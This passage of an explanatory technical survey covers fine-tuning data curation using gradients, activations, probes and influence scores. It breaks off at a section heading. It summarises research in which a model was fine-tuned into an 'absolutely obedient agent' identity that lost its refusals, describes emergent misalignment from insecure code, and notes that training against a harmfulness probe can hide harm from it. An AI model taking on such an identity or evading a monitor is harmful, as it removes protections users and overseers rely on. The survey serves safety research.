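# Curating fine-tuning data with signals read from model internals

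## Fine-tuning data, model internals and the limits of text filters

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been trained on a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The result depends heavily on the training examples, so developers curate them by dropping some, correcting others and deciding how much of each kind to include. In most curation, a person, a moderation tool or another language model reads and judges the text. Newer methods decide what to do with an example based on what happens inside the model when it processes that example.

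### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Most current assistants go through several rounds of fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a fully open model fine-tuned in three common stages: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the responses in a set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a response. The model predicts the response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the response's tokens more likely. Developers usually train the model to predict only the response, not the prompt, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

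Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs. For each prompt the dataset holds a chosen and a rejected response, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y_c)$ and $\pi(y_r)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and the rejected response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Only the gap between the two responses matters, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further, and Lambert notes that this does happen. The word "chosen" can also mislead. In the Olmo 3 pairs that Lambert describes, a large model wrote the chosen responses and a much smaller one wrote the rejected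 ones, so the label shows which model wrote a response, not whether the response is safe.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of training on given responses. A scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or, for mathematics, a rule that checks the final result.

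### Activations, gradients, probes and features

For every token, a language model passes a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, up through a stack of layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a shared channel that each layer adds to in two ways. The layer's attention mechanism adds information gathered from other tokens, and a small network adds the result of transforming the vector at its own position. The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation. It depends on context, so the word "bank" produces one activation in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

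The gradient of an example is the direction and size of the weight change that training on it would produce. (Training actually moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss, but the sign doesn't matter when comparing two examples.) It has an entry for every weight, often billions, so researchers compress it before use. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, favour it as a signal because it reflects how an example changes the model, regardless of the example's surface appearance. Researchers also use gradients to compute many influence scores, which estimate how much adding or removing one training example changes a chosen behaviour.

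A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from labelled texts and, for a linear probe, fit one weight to each number in the activation vector. Suppose the vector had only three numbers, and a harmfulness probe had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an offset of −1. A request with the activation (1.2, 0.4, 0.6) would score 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.79. A request with the activation (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) would score −1.3, a probability of 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first request.

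Such a probe measures position along a single direction. Adding 1 to the first number and 2 to the second changes the activation but not the score, because the two changes cancel. As Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards*, an accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.

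A probe needs labels for a property chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction. Researchers then work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million features of OpenAI's GPT-4o this way. One feature responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

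Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad example above a random good one. If two bad examples score 0.9 and 0.6 and two good ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the bad example scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad examples are. In a pool of 100,000 examples of which 1,000 are bad, a detector that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones has an AUROC of roughly 0.9, but it would flag 10,800 examples, fewer than one in ten of them bad. That may be tolerable when a developer is discarding surplus training data, but it is a serious nuisance when a person has to investigate every flagged example.

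### Why reading the text is not enough

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear warning that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. The researchers fine-tuned two safety-trained models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

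| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

This figure is closely related to the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with in a test. Both depend on which requests the testers pick, any tricks they use to get past refusals, and who judges the replies, so comparing rates from different studies is not very informative. Within this study, the effect had the same direction in every case.

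Training settings also contributed. With the Alpaca data held fixed, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, and no data filter can repair that. Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca plus 500 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of reply to 19.7% of the harmful instructions.

Qi and colleagues also tested text filters directly. On 100 openly harmful answers, three standard moderation tools flagged between 17% and 27%, while GPT-4 as a judge flagged all of them, so a capable judge can catch openly harmful data. They then wrote ten conversations in which the model adopts the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. None of the filters, including GPT-4, flagged any of these. After ten passes over the ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of reply to 87.3% of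 harmful instructions, up from 0%, in tests that addressed it by its new name. A judge told to look for attempts to change the model's identity might well have caught these conversations, but GPT-4 was checking for violations of a usage policy. Alpaca is harder to filter because there is nothing obvious to tell the judge to look for.

A second warning is that fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data can cause broad misbehaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, and the model began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also caused it. Correct answers in the same subjects did not cause it, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more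 misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

The effect is sizable in newer work. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. On prompts from outside those fields, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned, respectively.

Emergent misalignment is in one way a weaker argument against text filters than the Alpaca result, because a good enough reader could remove the harmful examples. A competent programmer can spot a security hole, and a doctor can spot bad medical advice. But the reader cannot easily tell how far the damage will spread, because that depends on more than the content. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the prompts asked for the same kind of insecure code for teaching purposes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment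 with Persona Features* that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents full of villains and domination did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning them on the same content recast as instructions and responses did. A filter that scored text by how nasty it sounds would treat the two versions much alike.

Fine-tuning on some data with no evident flaw has also caused some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two training sets from a chemistry forum, one with the highest-voted answer to each question and one with the lowest. Both induced broad misalignment, and the low-voted set induced more. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour gave misaligned replies in 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent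 answers, respectively. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on flawed code. At rates this low, a judge's errors could account for much of the total, so these results are a reason for caution but do not prove that every dataset will do harm.

There is some direct evidence that internal signals pick up problems that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues mixed good and flawed examples in varying proportions. Their tests detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was flawed. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% flawed data, when the tests showed no misalignment. However, they measured the feature in the model after fine-tuning, so a developer could learn from it that something in the dataset is wrong, but not which examples to remove.

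### Four ways a signal enters training

Once a developer has a score for each example, they can remove the example, change its weight in training, relabel it or choose it from a larger pool. The gains can be considerable. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on model internals should lead to practical decisions. They cite a robotics study that used influence scores to find harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

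The simplest use of an internal signal is to filter a fixed pool of data once. Reddy and colleagues computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight processors, and removed the fifth whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses. They computed these similarity scores with a fixed model before the final training began, so nothing in that training rewards the model being trained for getting a better score.

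A signal can also supply the labels for preference pairs. A probe scores two responses to the same prompt, the better-scoring one becomes the chosen response, and DPO makes it more likely. The probe may still run only once, but its scores now determine which responses the model is trained to prefer. If the probe detects a polite tone rather than harmlessness, DPO trains the model to be polite.

When the signal is used as a reward, it guides the model throughout training, because it scores whatever the model currently writes. Prasad and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B this way to correct its own false claims. When run with the probes, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims initially, and the rest came from corrections to what it had written. During training, the reward probes read the activations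 of a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which describes a similar arrangement, explains that this prevents the model in training from raising its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads. The model can still learn to produce wording that the probe scores too highly.

The fourth route adds the signal to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The total loss is then the ordinary task loss plus a coefficient $\lambda$ times a penalty computed from the activations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a loss of this form to tie activations to human-labelled concepts, and a developer could use the output of a harmfulness probe as the penalty. Training would then adjust the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score. This could make the model less harmful, or it could shift the activations so that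 the probe no longer detects the harm.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, group the methods differently. They treat filtering data and correcting the reward as versions of one operation, which stops training from crediting a response for an unwanted trait. Their two other methods, adding a concept direction to the activations during training and asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt, act on the model without scoring any example. When they planted traits such as overconfidence in a model's training data, all four methods substantially reduced those traits, although filtering was less reliable for broad, diffuse ones. The grouping makes sense for someone who cares only about the model's final behavior, but it leaves out how much opportunity training has to optimize against the signal, which is far greater with a loss term than with a filtering pass.

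That difference matters because developers also want to use probes to monitor a model's behaviour during or after training. Curation by internal signals therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a model trained on the curated data behaves better than one trained on data selected by a good text judge, without losing abilities. The second is how curation affects the signal, since a probe that has helped shape a model may no longer be a reliable measure of its behaviour.

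## Scoring an example by its gradient or its activations

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to retrain without it and compare the two models. This takes one extra training run per example, which is impractical for all but very small datasets. Even *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025), which estimates the result of such retraining, compares its estimates with real retraining for only 30 examples.

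Influence scores estimate what that retraining would show. The best-justified scores combine gradients with information about the curvature of the loss. Comparing gradients alone takes less compute, and comparing activations takes the least because it doesn't require computing a gradient for any training example.

### Influence functions and gradient dot products

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation starts from a model whose weights $\theta^*$ minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples:

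$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $\ell(z_i,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z_i$, which is low when the model gives the example's response a high probability. Now give one example $z$ slightly more weight by adding $\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$ to the total. The minimum moves to new weights $\theta_\varepsilon$, where the gradient of the new total is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

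If $\varepsilon$ is small, the new weights are close to the old ones, and $\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon)$ is approximately $\nabla L(\theta^*)+H(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)$. The first of these two terms is zero because $\theta^*$ was a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights gives

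$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

What the developer cares about is the loss on some target $z'$, such as a harmful response. To first order, the change in that loss is the target's gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$\ell(z',\theta_\varepsilon)-\ell(z',\theta^*)\approx-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z',\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$$

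Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The influence score, $\nabla\ell(z',\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)$, is positive when removing $z$ would raise the target loss, meaning that training on $z$ made the target response more likely. A developer would remove high-scoring examples if the targets are harmful responses and keep them if the targets are correct solutions to math problems.

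The inverse Hessian is the expensive part. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. In 2020 Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training run instead of disturbing its end point. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. The target loss therefore changes by approximately

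$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z',\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

TracIn adds up these dot products over checkpoints saved during training. Apart from scale, each dot product is the influence score with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. But TracIn estimates how much the training steps on an example lowered the target loss, while the influence score estimates what a model trained without the example would do.

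A model with two weights shows what the Hessian contributes. Suppose the target gradient is (2, 1) and $H$ is diagonal with entries 8 and 1, so the loss curves eight times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The table lists three scores for each of three training examples. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions.

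| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Influence with Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 8 | 0.89 | 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.60 | 0.5 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step on A would lower the target loss by about 0.08, and a step on C would raise it by about 0.03. By dot product, A is the most helpful example and C is harmful. But a step on A changes only the first weight, which the rest of the training data strongly constrains. When the Hessian discounts that direction by a factor of eight, B ranks above A, and C helps the target slightly. Cosine similarity also ranks B above A, but because A's gradient is long.

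### Making gradients small enough to store

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned the dot product into a practical method for choosing fine-tuning data, and later papers commonly use it as a baseline. The developer supplies a small target set that demonstrates a skill, sometimes with a single example per subtask, and LESS ranks a large pool of training examples by how well their gradients align with those of the target set.

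Computing the scores requires checkpoints from a training run, but the developer wants the scores before choosing what to train on. Xia and colleagues therefore do a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool, saving a checkpoint after each of four passes. The warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. For Llama-2-7B, the gradient for these matrices has less than 2% as many entries as the full gradient. Multiplying it by a random matrix of 1s and −1s then compresses it to 8,192 numbers while approximately preserving dot products between gradients.

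Two corrections adapt the score to how developers fine-tune models in practice. The first accounts for Adam, the optimizer most of them use. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and sets each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with large gradients do not move proportionally further. LESS therefore replaces the training example's gradient with $\Gamma$, the step Adam would take on that example.

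The other correction deals with length. An example's gradient is the average over the tokens in its response, and longer responses tend to have smaller averages. Dot products therefore favoured short responses, and models trained on the resulting selections did markedly worse. Xia and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which gives the score

$$\sum_i \bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

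where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after pass $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass. If the target set covers several subtasks, an example keeps its best score on any of them. Training on the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples often gave better results than training on the whole pool, and gradients from a small model could select useful data for a larger one.

The target set determines what the score measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) scores examples without a target set. It favours examples whose gradients shrink by a similar amount during training in five small adapters trained side by side on GPT-2. In 19 of 24 comparisons by a language-model judge, the selected data matched or beat random subsets and a strong rival filter. A score like this can find examples that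 a model learns from steadily, but it does not show whether what the model learns is useful or harmful.

SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues published in October 2026, makes targeted gradient scores practical to compute for a full fine-tuning dataset. In each linear layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. SimpleLoRIF compresses each vector to 32 numbers before multiplying them, so it never has to hold the full gradient in memory. Summing the products gives a 32 × 32 matrix of 1,024 numbers. The method then approximates this matrix by the outer product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and stores only their 64 numbers.

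Comparing two examples doesn't require rebuilding either table. The similarity at each layer is $(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')$, and the total is the sum over layers. If the dot product is 0.5 for the two $u$ vectors and 0.4 for the two $v$ vectors, the layer contributes 0.2.

The backward pass takes up most of the remaining computing time. It computes gradients from the top of the network down and normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Reddy and colleagues stop it after the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. They chose four by testing how well similarity to the training data predicted which mathematics questions a model would newly get right after training. Four blocks gave an AUROC of 0.684 and a speedup of about 92%. Two blocks gave an AUROC of 0.65, and six or eight added little. These savings, together with the use of a small Qwen model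 of 0.6 billion weights to compute the gradients, cut the time for the dataset of nearly a million examples to about an hour on eight Nvidia H100s.

SimpleLoRIF also omits the Hessian. Reddy and colleagues argue that they need only a ranking of examples, not an accurate estimate of each one's effect. But the Hessian can also change the ranking, as it did for A and B above, which weakens their argument. Experiments would have to show whether it changes the ranking much in practice.

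### A test on secure and insecure code

Before filtering ordinary data, Reddy and colleagues tried the method on emergent misalignment. They used the insecure coding examples from Betley and colleagues' study and an equal number of closely matched secure ones. They also used a Qwen and a Mistral model that had already become misaligned through training on the insecure examples. They asked each model questions unrelated to code, had Anthropic's Claude pick out the clearly misaligned replies, and scored every coding example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those replies. Because none of the replies were about programming, a text filter would have had little basis for linking them to the code.

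The researchers then repeated the test with the original models, before training on insecure code, and with the two models' misaligned replies swapped. The table gives the AUROC for telling insecure from secure examples.

| Model that computes the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After, with its own replies | After, with the other model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
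| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The Mistral result is strong, but the Qwen result is weak. Qwen's AUROC of 0.604 means that an insecure example outscores a secure one about three times in five. With the replies exchanged, Qwen's AUROC is 0.247, which means that the secure examples usually scored higher. A developer who removed the top scorers would then have removed mostly secure code.

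The first column matters most for curation, because a developer filtering data before training has only the original model. In that column, the signal was close to chance for Qwen and slightly inverted for Mistral. Smaller untrained Qwen models did no better than 0.59. On this evidence, gradient similarity may help an investigator trace misbehaviour to its source after it appears, but it would not have caught the insecure code beforehand. These results do not establish how well the method filters ordinary data. Reddy and colleagues' large filtering run, which produced the SafeTulu dataset, used an untrained model and more familiar targets.

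Some of the separation could also come from familiarity, because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and training on an example changes its gradient. Familiarity cannot explain the whole pattern, since changing only the target replies moved Qwen's AUROC from 0.604 to 0.247. It could still explain Mistral's result, because changing the replies made little difference there. Testing a model fine-tuned on the secure half would help show whether familiarity contributes.

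### Comparing activations instead

Activations take much less compute than gradients because they need only a forward pass. The simplest method runs every candidate and target example through the model, averages each example's activations over its tokens, and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to the targets. Unlike a gradient score, this similarity score is not derived from the effect of training. It rests on the assumption that examples the model represents similarly will have similar effects when the model is trained on them.

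*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of the two approaches. Its version of activation similarity, called RDS+, uses activations from the last layer and weights tokens by their position. It then cycles through the target examples, selecting the closest remaining candidate for each, so that no single target dominates. The researchers selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, covering skills such as mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and chat, first from a pool of 200,000 examples and then from a pool of 5.8 million. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table gives average scores.

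| Selection method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ (activation similarity) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 44.2 | not run |
| Similarity by a separate text-embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Examples with the highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

LESS would have needed three gradient computations for each of the 5.8 million examples, which exceeded the researchers' budget. But it clearly beat RDS+ on one of the seven tests, multilingual question answering, with 57.5 against 52.3. The text-embedding model also compares examples by meaning, but it has no access to the model being trained. On the large pool, selecting examples by the trained model's own activations scored about four points higher than using the text-embedding model.

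RDS+ also worked at a more realistic scale, when Ivison and colleagues used it to select 326,000 examples from the same pool for all seven tests at once. The resulting model averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for a human-curated mixture of the same size and 50.8 for the entire pool. Counting the computation used for scoring, RDS+ became worthwhile only at about this size. For smaller selections, it would have been better to use that computation to train on more random data.

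The choice of targets can undo these gains. When Ivison and colleagues drew their target examples from a general set of difficult user requests instead of the tests themselves, the average fell only to 50.4. In a second experiment with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered the average from 76.1 to 67.3, well below random selection at about 74.7. They did not evaluate safety, so their results show that activation similarity can find data for a skill but leave open whether it can find data that weakens refusals.

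Other comparisons are less favourable to activations. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler activation-based method on a pool of reasoning data. Choosing 5% of the pool by activation similarity gave an average score of 41.8, against 43.9 for LESS and 43.4 for random choice. The details of the averaging and selection evidently matter a good deal. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that compressed activation vectors beat RDS+ by 0.66 to 1.54 points when selecting from two million examples.

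Plain activation similarity has an obvious weakness in that it takes no account of learning. He, Li and colleagues, in *TRACE*, published in 2026, bring learning back in without computing a gradient for each candidate. After a short warm-up, they train the model for a single step on the whole target set. They then run every candidate through the model as it was before the step and as it is after, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Writing $h(x;\theta)$ for the activations on example $x$, the change is approximately

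$$\delta h(x)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta h(x;\theta)\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta)$$

The first factor describes how sensitive the activations on $x$ are to the weights, and the second is the direction in which training on the target set moves the weights. TRACE selects the candidates whose activations change in the same direction as those of the target examples.

For example, when the target was a Russian question about a passage of text, plain activation similarity ranked a Russian counting riddle as the best match in the pool, although it shares only the language and not the task. TRACE ranked a Spanish question about a passage of text highest.

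Llama-3.1-8B averaged 68.4 on three tests when trained on the 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples that TRACE selected, compared with 67.2 for a method based on a sparse autoencoder, 66.3 for training on the full pool and 65.1 for LESS. On the other two models, TRACE's lead over the best alternative was less than one point. The 68.4 comes from activations at layer 15, while layers 11 to 14 gave between 67.0 and 67.5, roughly level with the sparse autoencoder method. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the layer in advance. At layer 11, measuring the change between two warm-up checkpoints, with no step on the target set, worked slightly better than the full method, so the evidence that the target step produces the gain is mixed.

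### Fragile approximations

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Large neural networks usually meet neither condition, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the loss is flat or curves downward in some directions. If it is perfectly flat in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers can repair the formula, typically by adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but this changes what the score estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that, for neural networks, the score describes how a trained model would respond to more weight on an example. It does not directly predict the result of retraining without that example.

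Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the scores are useful anyway. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without any sentence that their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They took the test sentences that only the model trained on all the data handled correctly. The removed sentences must have made the difference, so a good influence score should rank them near the top.

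They compared plain gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian, with K-FAC and TrackStar, which approximate the Hessian in different ways. Averaged over many examples, the scores were usually higher for the relevant sentences than for the rest, but individual rankings were much less reliable. For sentences such as "There are few cars", at best 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right construction. The best result was only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. Keyword search, which uses no information from the model, found the reflexives perfectly.

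Some of the apparent errors were reasonable, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The errors on facts are harder to justify. In the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned just one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both.

Plain gradient similarity, which SimpleLoRIF uses, was consistently the weakest of the three methods. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with one random seed per setting. They also cite earlier work on fine-tuning in which plain gradients often did as well as a close relative of K-FAC. The Hessian may therefore matter less for a fine-tuning filter than it did in their test. The paper also cites evidence that a target defined by a concept inside the model is more specific than a loss on a sample response, which picks up generic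 features of the text.

### Sensitivity to wording

If a score reflects what an example teaches, rewording the target examples should hardly affect it. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of each target set that differed only in wording or formatting, and used LESS to select the top 5% of a pool with each version. On average, two selections shared 48% of the examples that appeared in either one for Llama-2-7B, and 40% for Qwen3-4B.

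For selections of equal size, this means roughly 65% and 57% of the examples stayed the same. Two random selections would share about 5%, so the score reflects something stable. But the selection can still change a lot. In the worst case, mathematics problems with Qwen, a change of wording replaced more than three-quarters of the examples.

Gu and colleagues address this by using the gradient from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are large but change little when the wording changes, and by blending in a ranking by text similarity. This raised the overlap to 58% and 49%, mostly because of the choice of layer. The best layers were always near the middle of the network, which is also where TRACE worked best. SimpleLoRIF uses the last four blocks because they need the least compute, so it may be more sensitive to wording than it needs to be. A developer could check this by rewording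 the harmful targets and counting how many of the removed examples change.

Retraining on the more stable selections improved average accuracy by only about one to two points over random choice, and the gain over LESS was statistically significant for Llama but not for Qwen. Many examples seem to be close substitutes, so two very different selections can produce similar models. This helps a developer who wants a useful dataset, but it is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to know which examples caused a failure, because a different phrasing of the same failure could lead to different examples.

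Correcting for length can introduce another surface bias. Sindlinger and colleagues, like Xia and colleagues, scaled all gradients to the same norm. Of the sentences ranked highest for facts, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place name followed by a date. The researchers attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention a lot of weight when the sentence has few other words.

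### Why individual scores do not add up

An influence score describes a single example, but a filter removes thousands at once. Suppose that ten examples teach the same lesson and any one of them is enough. Even perfect leave-one-out scores would all be close to zero, and so would their sum, although removing all ten would remove the lesson. Gradient similarity has the opposite fault because it gives all ten examples high scores, so a developer who selects the top scorers may fill the dataset with near-copies.

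*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains why researchers accept scores that ignore interactions between examples. If scores add up, the best group of a given size consists of the highest-scoring examples, and a developer can compute the scores once and reuse them for any size. Accounting for interactions requires a score for each pair of examples, or for larger groups. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for pairs, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a compact model of the interactions to cover larger groups.

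The standard retraining test for influence scores does not fully expose the problem. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes the test, which uses 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. The researcher adds up the scores of the examples in each half to predict that model's loss, then checks how well the predicted order of the 100 models matches the real one. Each half usually contains some of every kind of example, so the test rarely covers the removal of a whole group of similar examples. Methods that use activations can also do well on this test. *STRIDE* (2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy on pre-training data with a method that learns shifts in activations to imitate retraining on subsets.

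The cost of ignoring interactions shows up clearly when the selection is small. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, use gradient scores similar to those in LESS, but they subtract a penalty for similarity within the selection. For a selection $S$, they try to maximize

$$\sum_{x\in S}\text{Rel}(x)-\lambda\sum_{\substack{x,x'\in S\\x\neq x'}}w(x,x')$$

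where $\text{Rel}(x)$ is an example's total similarity to the targets, $w(x,x')$ is the similarity between the gradients of two selected examples, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The procedure adds one example at a time, so an example that closely resembles earlier choices needs a higher relevance score to get in. With only 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000, this beat LESS on all the tests and matched or exceeded full-data training on Mistral-7B. The full method also generates some new examples, but the penalty accounted for most of the gain, and the advantage grew as the selection shrank.

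Some targets can also dominate the selection at the expense of others. Dai and colleagues found that influence scores ran much higher for some skills than for others, for reasons largely unrelated to how much the model stood to gain. LESS therefore chose much of its data for a test of general knowledge, and often did worse than random choice even on that test. Its average score was slightly higher than that of random choice with 5% of the data, but lower with 15%, at 45.2 against 45.7. Dai and colleagues put the scores for every target on a common scale, then repeatedly added the example that most improved the selection for the target it served worst. This raised the average to 46.1. A safety filter with a mixed target set could have the same problem. If violent responses happened to produce higher scores than fraudulent ones, the filter would remove mostly data related to violence.

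Near-copies do less harm when a developer is removing examples than when selecting them. They tend to get similar scores, so a filter that removes the top of the ranking will usually remove them together. But if the cutoff falls in the middle of a group of near-copies, the ones left behind can still have the same effect on the model. Adding up individual scores won't detect this. The developer has to retrain without the removed examples and compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number at random.

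## Finding harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

A training example is safety-degrading if including it makes the trained model comply with more harmful requests. Its text can be entirely innocent, like most of the text in Alpaca. The effect depends on the model, the training settings and the rest of the data, so an example that weakens one model's refusals may not affect another's.

Researchers test methods for finding such examples in two ways. In a concentration test, they train a model only on the flagged examples and check whether it becomes less safe than a model trained on the same number of random ones. In a removal test, they train on everything except the flagged examples and check whether the model becomes safer than it would after random removal. A good concentration result is weak evidence that removal will work, though papers often cite it as support. A developer who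 wants to filter a dataset needs the removal result.

### Harmful anchors and safe anchors

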